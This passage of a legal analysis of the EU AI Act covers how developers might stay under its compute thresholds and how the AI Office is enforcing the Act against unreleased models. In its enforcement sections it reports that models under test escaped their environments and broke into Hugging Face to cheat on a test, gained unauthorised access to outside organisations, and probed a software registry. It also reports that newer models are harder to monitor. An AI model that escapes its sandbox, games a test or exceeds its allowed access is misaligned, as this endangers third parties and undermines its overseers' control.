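The legislators did provide for circumvention of the Act's best-known number. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. For a typical large language model, the guidelines estimate the number of calculations, *C*, as:

**C ≈ 6 × P × D**

*P* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and *D* is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^11 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would take 1.02 × 10^25 operations, which exceeds the threshold.

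The developer also has to count the computation behind any unpublished synthetic data, including data it threw away. Suppose one trillion of its 16 trillion tokens are the best tenth of 10 trillion it generated with a model of the same size. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, which adds 2 × 10^11 × 10^13 = 2 × 10^24 operations. The total is 1.16 × 10^25, so the presumption applies.

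The same guidelines leave some gaps:

- If the developer makes the synthetic data public, it need not count the cost of generating them, and its total falls back to 9.6 × 10^24.
- An estimate may be wrong by up to 30 per cent. A developer could honestly report 9.6 × 10^24 when the true figure was 1.2 × 10^25.
- In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one, and the developer need not count the larger model's training. It could spend 10^26 operations on the large model and release only a very capable small one.

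Yew and colleagues predicted that developers would use distillation in this way. But a developer that distils its own model can't be sure this will work, because elsewhere the guidelines treat everything a provider develops from one large training run as the same model. They also mention distillation as a technique that blurs the boundaries between models.

A model trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations can still face the stricter duties. The legal test is whether its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and passing the compute threshold only creates a presumption that they do. Articles 51(1)(b) and 52(4) let the Commission designate a model with equivalent capabilities or impact, based on criteria such as benchmark results and the number of business users. A court would therefore have little need to rely on the Act's purpose to cover such a model.

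By staying below the threshold, the developer mainly gains time and a better position in a dispute. Above the threshold, it must notify the Commission within two weeks, and its duties apply even while it contests the classification. To win, it needs arguments that "manifestly" call the presumption into question, the standard that ByteDance failed to meet under the DMA. Below the threshold, it need not notify anyone, and its duties start when the Commission tells it that the model has been designated, or arguably earlier if the model already matched the most advanced ones.

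The threshold may change. Bertuzzi wrote in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that the threshold reflected the technology of 2023 and that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. Experts and EU governments had asked for an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The July amendments did not change the number. If the Commission raises it, some models could lose the presumption of systemic risk without having changed.

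### Just under a third of the original training

A company that modifies someone else's model may become the provider of a new one, but the Act does not specify when. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation.

If the original model was trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the limit for a modification is a third of that, or 10^25. A company that modifies the model with 9.9 × 10^24 operations stays just below the limit, even though it has used almost enough computation to train a model with presumed systemic risk from scratch. If the company did not know the original figure and could not estimate it, the guidelines would set the limit at a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and the same modification would be far above it.

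The literal argument is that 33 per cent is not more than a third. But the guidelines call the fraction only an "indicative criterion". Their underlying test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. If it does, a regulator could rely on Article 3(3), which defines a provider as anyone who develops a model and places it on the market under their own name. The fraction is also a poor measure of danger, because researchers have removed models' safety training with very little computation.

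The guidelines do not explain how to treat repeated changes. A company could modify the model using 9 × 10^24 operations in March and the same number in September, a total of 60 per cent of the original computation, and argue that each modification was below the limit. A court concerned with effectiveness would probably add the two modifications together.

### What the guidelines and the Code are worth

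The guidelines do not bind companies, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. A company fined after following the one-third rule would have good grounds for appeal. The Act allows such fines only for intentional or negligent breaches, and the General Court held the Commission to its own published guidelines in Qualcomm's case. The court could still reject the company's interpretation of the Act.

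The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out measures on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary. A developer can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, and the Commission may reduce a fine because of it. Unlike official technical standards, however, the Code does not create a legal presumption of compliance. The European Union's 2026 amendments describe such codes as having "limited legal effect" and remove the Commission's power to give the Code general validity. Developers that do not sign must show compliance by other means and can expect more requests for information.

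Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI have signed the Code of Practice, according to the newsletter item *GPAI Signatory Taskforce*. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the chapter on safety and security, saying that other parts of the Code would harm innovation and that the copyright provisions were an overreach. Meta refused to sign, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

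Meta's objection is textualist in spirit, since it wants the Commission to hold it to the law that legislators passed, which is a lawful position. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI are also American, and they signed, so a shared legal culture does not explain why Meta and xAI chose differently.

### Grok on X

Around the start of 2026, users of X asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in bikinis. In January, the Commission brought a case under the Digital Services Act over whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of building Grok into its service.

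The AI Act now applies as well. The 2026 amendments make the AI Office the only supervisor, under the Act, of AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines. With some exceptions, it also supervises systems based on a general-purpose model from the same company or corporate group. The Act previously mentioned only the same provider, so a group could have avoided this supervision by putting its model and its chatbot in separate companies. Because the Act now covers groups, the AI Office also supervises Grok's separate app, even though the app is not part of X and X's DSA duties do not cover it.

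For AI inside a very large platform, a recital makes the DSA's risk assessments and audits the "first point of entry". The same recital preserves the AI Office's power to investigate and punish breaches afterwards, and the article itself sets no order. Both points weaken an argument X might make, that the AI Office has to wait for the DSA case to finish. The recital also gives companies some protection, because officials may use information from one law's proceedings in the other's only if the company agrees, and they must take earlier fines for the same conduct into account.

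Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also banned AI systems that generate realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent. According to ComplexDiscovery's *EU Rewrites the AI Act's Clock and Bans Nudification Tools* (2026), a provider breaks the ban if such images are the system's intended purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A separate ban covers child sexual abuse material on the same conditions. Breaches carry the Act's highest fines.

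A company can't defend a general image generator just by saying that it wasn't designed for nudity. The company must also take account of foreseeable attempts to get round its safeguards, so a filter that blocks the word "naked" but not its obvious synonyms would probably not be enough.

The ban's recital excludes "realistic partially nude depictions where intimate parts are not revealed", so the ban would not cover many of Grok's bikini pictures, although they humiliate their victims much as the banned images do. A purposive argument would have little chance against this exclusion, because the legislators spelled it out and defended it as a protection for free expression. The DSA may be more useful, because it requires very large platforms to assess risks such as gender-based violence, whether or not each image is illegal.

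### Marking AI-generated content

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark synthetic audio, images, video and text in a form that machines can detect. The marking must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible, so a label that disappears in a screenshot may not be enough if better methods exist. The duty does not cover tools that assist with standard editing or do not "substantially alter" the user's input. The maker of a photo app could call almost any change editing, but it would still have to explain why replacing half the picture does not substantially alter it.

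A company probably gains most from a nominal human reviewer under Article 50(4). Organisations that publish AI-generated text on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it, unless the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and someone takes editorial responsibility. A news site could have one employee approve hundreds of articles an hour and argue that a human had reviewed them all. The exception is meant for text that somebody has actually checked, so a court would have to decide how much checking counts as review.

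The Commission supplemented these duties with a code of practice in June 2026 and guidelines in July, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. By August more than 180 organisations, including OpenAI, had signed the code, the Chinese business journalist 高 (2026) reported in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. OpenAI said it would extend its marking methods to text as standards matured. Article 50(2) already covers text, so in the meantime OpenAI may have to argue that reliable marking is not yet feasible.

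### The timetable as amended

The amending act postponed the high-risk rules, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of general-purpose model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Fines for those providers; duties to disclose and mark AI-generated content |
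| 2 December 2026 | Bans on sexual imagery made without consent and on child sexual abuse material; marking by generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and education (originally August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products (originally August 2027) |
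| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

A company can also take advantage of the transitional rules. A high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk requirements start to apply stays outside them until its design changes significantly. According to a recital, one unit is enough to qualify the whole model. A manufacturer could therefore sell a single unit in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years. The legislators accepted this reading in writing, so the only argument that might defeat it is abuse of law, perhaps if the single sale was a sham.

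Developers of older general-purpose models have a similar advantage. They have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, and the Commission treats later versions they build from the same large training run as the same model. This broad interpretation of "model" works against a developer that distils its own most powerful model, but it could let a company keep improving an older model until August 2027 without having to meet the duties.

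## How is the AI Office enforcing the Act, and does it reach models that were never released?

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By then, models that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing had broken into other organisations' computer systems. The Act mostly applies to models that a company has placed on the EU market, and OpenAI kept at least one of the models involved for its own use, so it is unclear how far the AI Office can act on these incidents.

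### Powers, staff and first requests

The AI Office can first demand documents and information. A provider that ignores the demand or gives a misleading answer risks a fine for that alone. If the answers are insufficient, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and evaluate it. It can then ask the provider to correct a breach, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) writes that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but lawyers disagree about whether it can do so for every model.

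Few people are available to do this work. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 people in July. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 for the AI safety unit.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Agence Europe put the number of recipients at more than 30, nearly one for each member of the evaluation unit.

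The requests were titled "Simple request for information". The DMA and the DSA use the same phrase for the milder of two instruments; the stronger is a formal decision ordering a company to reply. Providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55, which requires them to assess and reduce that risk. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Commission separately pressed providers that had not published a summary of their training data.

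In mid-October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the incidents. Constantin adds that both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents that the AI Office found insufficient. "Investigating" may overstate what has happened, because a request for information is not an accusation of a breach.

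Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission sent the two companies further questions in November. It asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are harder to monitor. By early December, the AI Office had not announced an evaluation, a corrective measure or a fine.

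Some Europeans find this too slow. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. In an open letter, campaign groups and researchers urged EU leaders to ensure evaluations, removal from the market and fines if needed. They also pointed out that the strictest duties depend on what providers declare, such as how much computing power they used, and that the EU needs staff who can check those declarations.

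### The tests and the models involved

In July, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that they did so to cheat on the test. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. In September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test.

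The law may treat the models in a single incident differently. Stan says the OpenAI models involved included Sol, the company's flagship. But *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes this finding from OpenAI's technical report: an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the incident".

Lawyers call a developer's use of its own model inside the company "internal deployment". *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) notes that it can be temporary or permanent. OpenAI, for example, used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, while other models are never released. Companies' unreleased models are often their most capable, and companies increasingly use them to build the next generation. Pistillo cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that in early 2026 internal models were on average about two months ahead of public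 ones.

A Californian law, Senate Bill 53, expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models. The AI Act has no equivalent provision, so lawyers have to infer from more general provisions whether it covers models that were never released. If American firms had trouble in Europe because they prefer plain statutory wording, California's law is closer to what they prefer on this point than the AI Act is.

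### The case for leaving internal models out

Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to companies that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, but for general-purpose models it lists only placing on the market. A lawyer can infer from this omission that the legislators chose not to cover a model that a company only uses internally. The Commission used the same kind of argument when it rejected Apple's security restrictions on links.

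Two further provisions support this reading. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those "used for research, development or prototyping activities" before their developer places them on the market. Article 2(8) exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service, which includes cybersecurity tests of an unreleased model.

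Recital 97 also seems to favour the companies. It says that duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes", provided that these are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Weil, a New York law firm, relies on this recital, which is the kind of text Kaminski and Selbst worried American lawyers would overlook. The firm tells clients that the Act generally does not cover internal use, and lists both conditions.

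The AI Office's powers also fit this reading, because nobody can withdraw or recall a model that was never on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, describes the Act as product legislation and says there is no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing.

### The case for covering them

Pistillo's best argument for coverage depends on the difference between a model and a system. A model on its own can do little. To write code or run experiments, it needs software around it, with access to files, tools and computing power, and the combination is an AI system. The argument then has three steps:

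1. Under Article 3(11), putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". A company that gives its EU staff an internal coding agent has arguably done this.
2. Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model counts as placed on the market.
3. The duties for general-purpose models therefore apply, although no customer has ever used the model.

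Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, agree with the first step. They read "putting into service" as including systems that an organisation develops for in-house use, although their concern is university researchers, who may become providers without realising it.

Pistillo also considers a more direct argument, that a company's use of a model in its own business might itself count as making the model available on the market. Article 3(10) defines that as supplying a model for others to distribute or for use on the market "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The Commission's guidelines give the argument some support, because they list use for internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market. Weil, however, finds the two conditions of Recital 97 in the guidelines as well. Pistillo doubts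 that "placing on the market" naturally means using something yourself, and notes that this reading would leave little difference between that phrase and "putting into service". This is the weaker argument, because the legislators evidently thought the two phrases described different things.

A third argument is that if the Act covered internal systems but not internal general-purpose models, it would regulate a company's weaker AI and exempt its most powerful, which would be odd for a law concerned with systemic risk. This outcome is less odd than it first appears, because the Act's strictest rules for systems depend on how they are used. An internal recruitment tool comes under the Act because it affects applicants, however simple the software is.

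### Weak points in the argument for coverage

The second of the three steps rests on Recital 97. Under *Nilsson*, a recital can't override an article, and Article 3(9) already defines "placing on the market". Pistillo replies that a recital may still help clarify what an article means. That is right, but Recital 97 does more than clarify if it turns private use into market supply. A company can also quote the same recital's passage on purely internal processes.

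The two conditions in that passage may be hard for an AI company to meet. If an unreleased model writes much of the training code for the company's next product, the company would say that its engineers could have written the code themselves, so the model is not essential. That argument becomes less convincing the more work the model does. The condition about people's rights matters for the testing incidents, because a model that breaks into a real company may reach personal data. The AI Office could argue that such a process is no longer purely internal. The company would answer that the recital concerns the use it intended, not accidents.

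The argument's first step also requires use "in the Union", so it fails if a company in San Francisco lets only its Californian staff use a model. Article 2(1)(c) extends the Act to foreign providers whose system's output is used in the EU, and Pistillo suggests it could apply where an American laboratory sends an internal system's research results to its European office. But that provision covers systems and does not mention models. A company could therefore stay outside the Act by keeping its best model away from its European staff, which might cost less than complying. An EU court would probably notice how easily this defeats the rule, but the text limits the rule to the Union, and making the rule more effective is not a good reason to ignore that limit.

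### When is AI research scientific?

A company might also rely on Article 2(6), which exempts systems and models developed and put into service specifically "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". This exemption is probably too narrow to cover most of what AI companies do, even though they do a great deal of research.

The word "sole" excludes models with several uses from the research exemption, and general-purpose models nearly always have several. Recital 25 adds that other systems used for research remain subject to the Act, and it treats research aimed at products separately. Pistillo looks for the boundary in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also distinguishes scientific research from product development. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the boundary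 for AI may depend on a project's scale and purpose.

By that test, a small model that researchers train to misbehave so they can study the misbehaviour would be scientific, as would a model built to help them understand how neural networks compute. A model that makes the company's training runs cheaper would not count as scientific. Pistillo admits that scale is an imperfect guide, since the Large Hadron Collider is both enormous and scientific. The GDPR also takes a broader view of scientific research that includes privately funded work. Purpose can be unclear too, because a discovery about how models learn may end up in a later product.

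The narrow reading of the exemptions applies to universities as well as to OpenAI. Wernick and Meding see this as a drawback because academics often work with companies or publish their models for anyone to use. They propose changing the Act to give researchers more certainty, but they don't want courts to widen the exemptions so far that companies escape their duties.

### Early versions of released models

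The legal position is different if the company later releases the model. The European Commission told Soares that the provider of an advanced model must assess and reduce systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". This appears to contradict Article 2(8), which excludes testing before release from the Act.

The Act gives the Commission a good deal of support for applying duties before a model is released. Article 55 requires providers to deal with systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development", release or use. Under Article 52, the two-week deadline for notifying the Commission can start before training ends, once the provider knows that the model will meet the conditions for systemic risk. These provisions would achieve little if every duty began on release day. Under the Code of Practice, companies also assess risks throughout a model's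 life and continue development only if the risks are acceptable.

The two sets of provisions can be reconciled. Once a company has released a model, it is a provider with duties under Article 55, and it must be able to show that it dealt with the risks during development. The AI Office can then ask what happened in testing, and a company that tested carelessly will have trouble answering. A fine for an event during testing in March is harder to justify if the company released the model only in June, because Article 2(8) seemed to exclude the test in March. A fine is even harder to justify if the company cancels the release. The Commission's position would then impose duties on a model that never became a product, and the Commission would have to rely on Pistillo's three steps.

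### How strong is each reading?

An EU court would also consider the Act's objectives, which include protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Recital 25 also says that the Act should not undermine research and development. The court could cite the Act's purpose for either result, depending on which aim it thought Article 2 was meant to serve.

| Model | Main text for exclusion | Main text for coverage | Likely answer |
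|---|---|---|---|
| Already on the EU market | None | Article 55 | Covered |
| Early version of a model later released | Article 2(8) | Article 55, which mentions development | Probably covered, at least after release |
| Never released, but staff use it for their work | Article 2(1)(a) and part of Recital 97 | Article 3(11) with another part of Recital 97 | Uncertain, and only if the use is in the EU |
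| Never released and only tested | Articles 2(8) and 3(63) | A sentence in Article 2(8) on real-world testing | Probably not covered |

Article 2(8) also provides that the exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines this as a temporary trial outside a laboratory or simulated environment, carried out to gather data and check the system's conformity, which describes something a company plans. OpenAI and Anthropic did not plan to test their models on other companies' servers, so those tests do not seem to fit the definition, even though they took place in the real world in the ordinary sense of the words.

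An American textualist would follow the definition and find for the company. An EU court might ask why the legislators excluded laboratory testing. They probably did so because an experiment inside a laboratory harms nobody outside it, and that reason no longer applies once the model gets out. But the definition is fairly specific, a fine needs a clear legal basis, and *Illumina* shows that judges may refuse to extend the Commission's powers to a problem the legislators did not address. On balance, the companies have the better argument for a model they only tested, despite the purpose of the rule.

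Andrš is more cautious than Weil and warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope just because it stays in-house. That advice is sound for the case in the third row of the table, where a company could lose on ordinary reasoning, but it is less clearly right for the case in the fourth.

The AI Office may not have to decide whether the Act reaches models that were never released. Sol was among the models in the Hugging Face incident, and a provider with a covered model owes duties for it whether or not other models took part. If OpenAI built its internal research model from the same large training run as a released one, the two would also count as one model under the Commission's guidelines, and the internal model would no longer count as never released. A court could disagree, but the AI Office has a reason to ask where the internal model came from.

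The European Commission is open about its method of interpretation. In October it published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on the part of the Code about who in a company manages systemic risk. The report interprets those few pages by their ordinary meaning, surrounding text and purpose, and then considers proportionality and effectiveness. Companies that signed the Code now know that a literal reading may not be enough, even though the Code is voluntary.

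### Which incidents must a company report?

Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay". OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* found in September that the company had filed no formal report on an earlier incident, from May. Independent security researchers said OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, and tried to exploit a vulnerability. OpenAI said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account.

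A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew about the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Soares and Euractiv both say that the Act required one. The spokesperson's reported remarks do not include that claim, and Euractiv also says that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

The Act's wording gives OpenAI a reasonable defence. It defines a serious incident by its result, such as death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of obligations that protect fundamental rights. A failed intrusion attempt may produce none of these. The definition also refers to an AI system, while Article 55 concerns models, which suggests that legislators did not fully adapt the definition when they added the chapter on general-purpose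 AI.

The purposive argument for reporting is that the AI Office needs to know about near misses to prevent something worse, and that a company that waits for serious harm reports too late. But "leads to" serious harm is fairly clear wording, and the principle of effectiveness does not obviously extend it to attempts that cause no such harm.

The Code of Practice requires more of its signatories than the Act does. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that signatories must track, document and report serious incidents throughout a model's life, so testing is not exempt. The Code also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, which the Act's definition does not list, and gives a company five days to make its first report. OpenAI signed the Code, and in late July *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reported that the company had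 set out how its safety work follows it. OpenAI almost certainly knew about the reporting commitment, although it could still say that nothing in May amounted to a breach.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required OpenAI to report the incident it reported. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, suggests that it may not have. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argue that it did, but that it may not require reports of future incidents. An incident could fall outside the duty if a company tested a model it never released, the model entered someone else's system, and the owner noticed before any serious harm occurred. The company would then have two independent reasons not to report, one based on the Act's scope, because the model was never released, and one based on the definition of a serious incident,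 because no serious harm occurred.

### Misjudgement, open question or neglect?

The May incident is weak evidence that OpenAI misunderstood EU law. The company knew about the duty and used the reporting channel in July, possibly when it did not have to. A firm that always took the narrowest reading would not do that. But Euractiv suspects that OpenAI reads "serious incident" rather restrictively, because it reported only the most serious known incident and not another in which its agents had used a German-language website as an improvised discussion forum. Both can be true, since a company may report only the incidents it can't hide.

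On OpenAI's account of the facts, it is unclear whether the Act required a report. If the agents only retrieved public information, there was probably nothing to report. If the researchers are right, the answer depends on what the attempt achieved, which the AI Office is better placed than outsiders to find out.

Neglect may also have kept OpenAI from noticing the incident at first, and so from reporting it. Outside researchers made the incident public about four months later, and it is not known when OpenAI itself found out. Article 55 requires providers to keep track of incidents as well as report them, so failing to notice could itself be a breach, though one unrelated to purposive interpretation. In September, OpenAI announced an internal framework for reporting its models' misbehaviour faster, which suggests that it saw room for improvement.

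The timing may protect OpenAI from a fine for the first weeks. The law firm BCLP confirms that the duties for general-purpose models already applied in May. However, the Commission could not impose fines until August 2026. If the Act did require a report, the Commission could still argue that the failure to report continued after that.

### How the start compares with the platform laws

The Commission began more gently under the AI Act than under the DMA. Under the DMA, it opened formal cases less than three weeks after the gatekeepers' duties took effect and imposed the first fines 13 months later. Under the AI Act, it sent questions about three weeks after gaining its enforcement powers. AI providers, unlike Apple and Meta under the DMA, had also had a year in which their duties applied but the Commission could not enforce them. Mätzler describes supervision in that period as "very cooperative".

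The DSA is the closer model. Its duties applied to the first very large platforms from late August 2023. The Commission sent X a request for information that October, opened formal proceedings in December and imposed its first DSA fine two years later. Counting from August 2026, a first fine under the AI Act would come in September 2027 at the DMA's pace and in late 2028 at the DSA's. These dates are only rough guides, because the AI Office has fewer staff and less settled law to apply, and a serious incident could speed up enforcement.

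The Commission can already use the DSA for part of the problem. Uuk reports that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, so OpenAI must assess the risks the service poses to the public. But the DSA does not regulate how a company trains or tests a model, and an internal research model has no public users to count toward designation.

Slow enforcement is a bigger problem for AI models than for app stores. Apple's anti-steering terms were still in place when the Commission decided its case, but Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher in Dublin whom Soares quotes, expects AI providers to answer that they have fixed the fault, or have shut the model down and moved to another. Pandit would rather regulators said which precautions they may demand in future tests, such as cutting a model off from the internet until its developer has solved the safety problem. For a model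 that the developer never intends to release, the AI Office would first have to show that the Act lets it demand anything.
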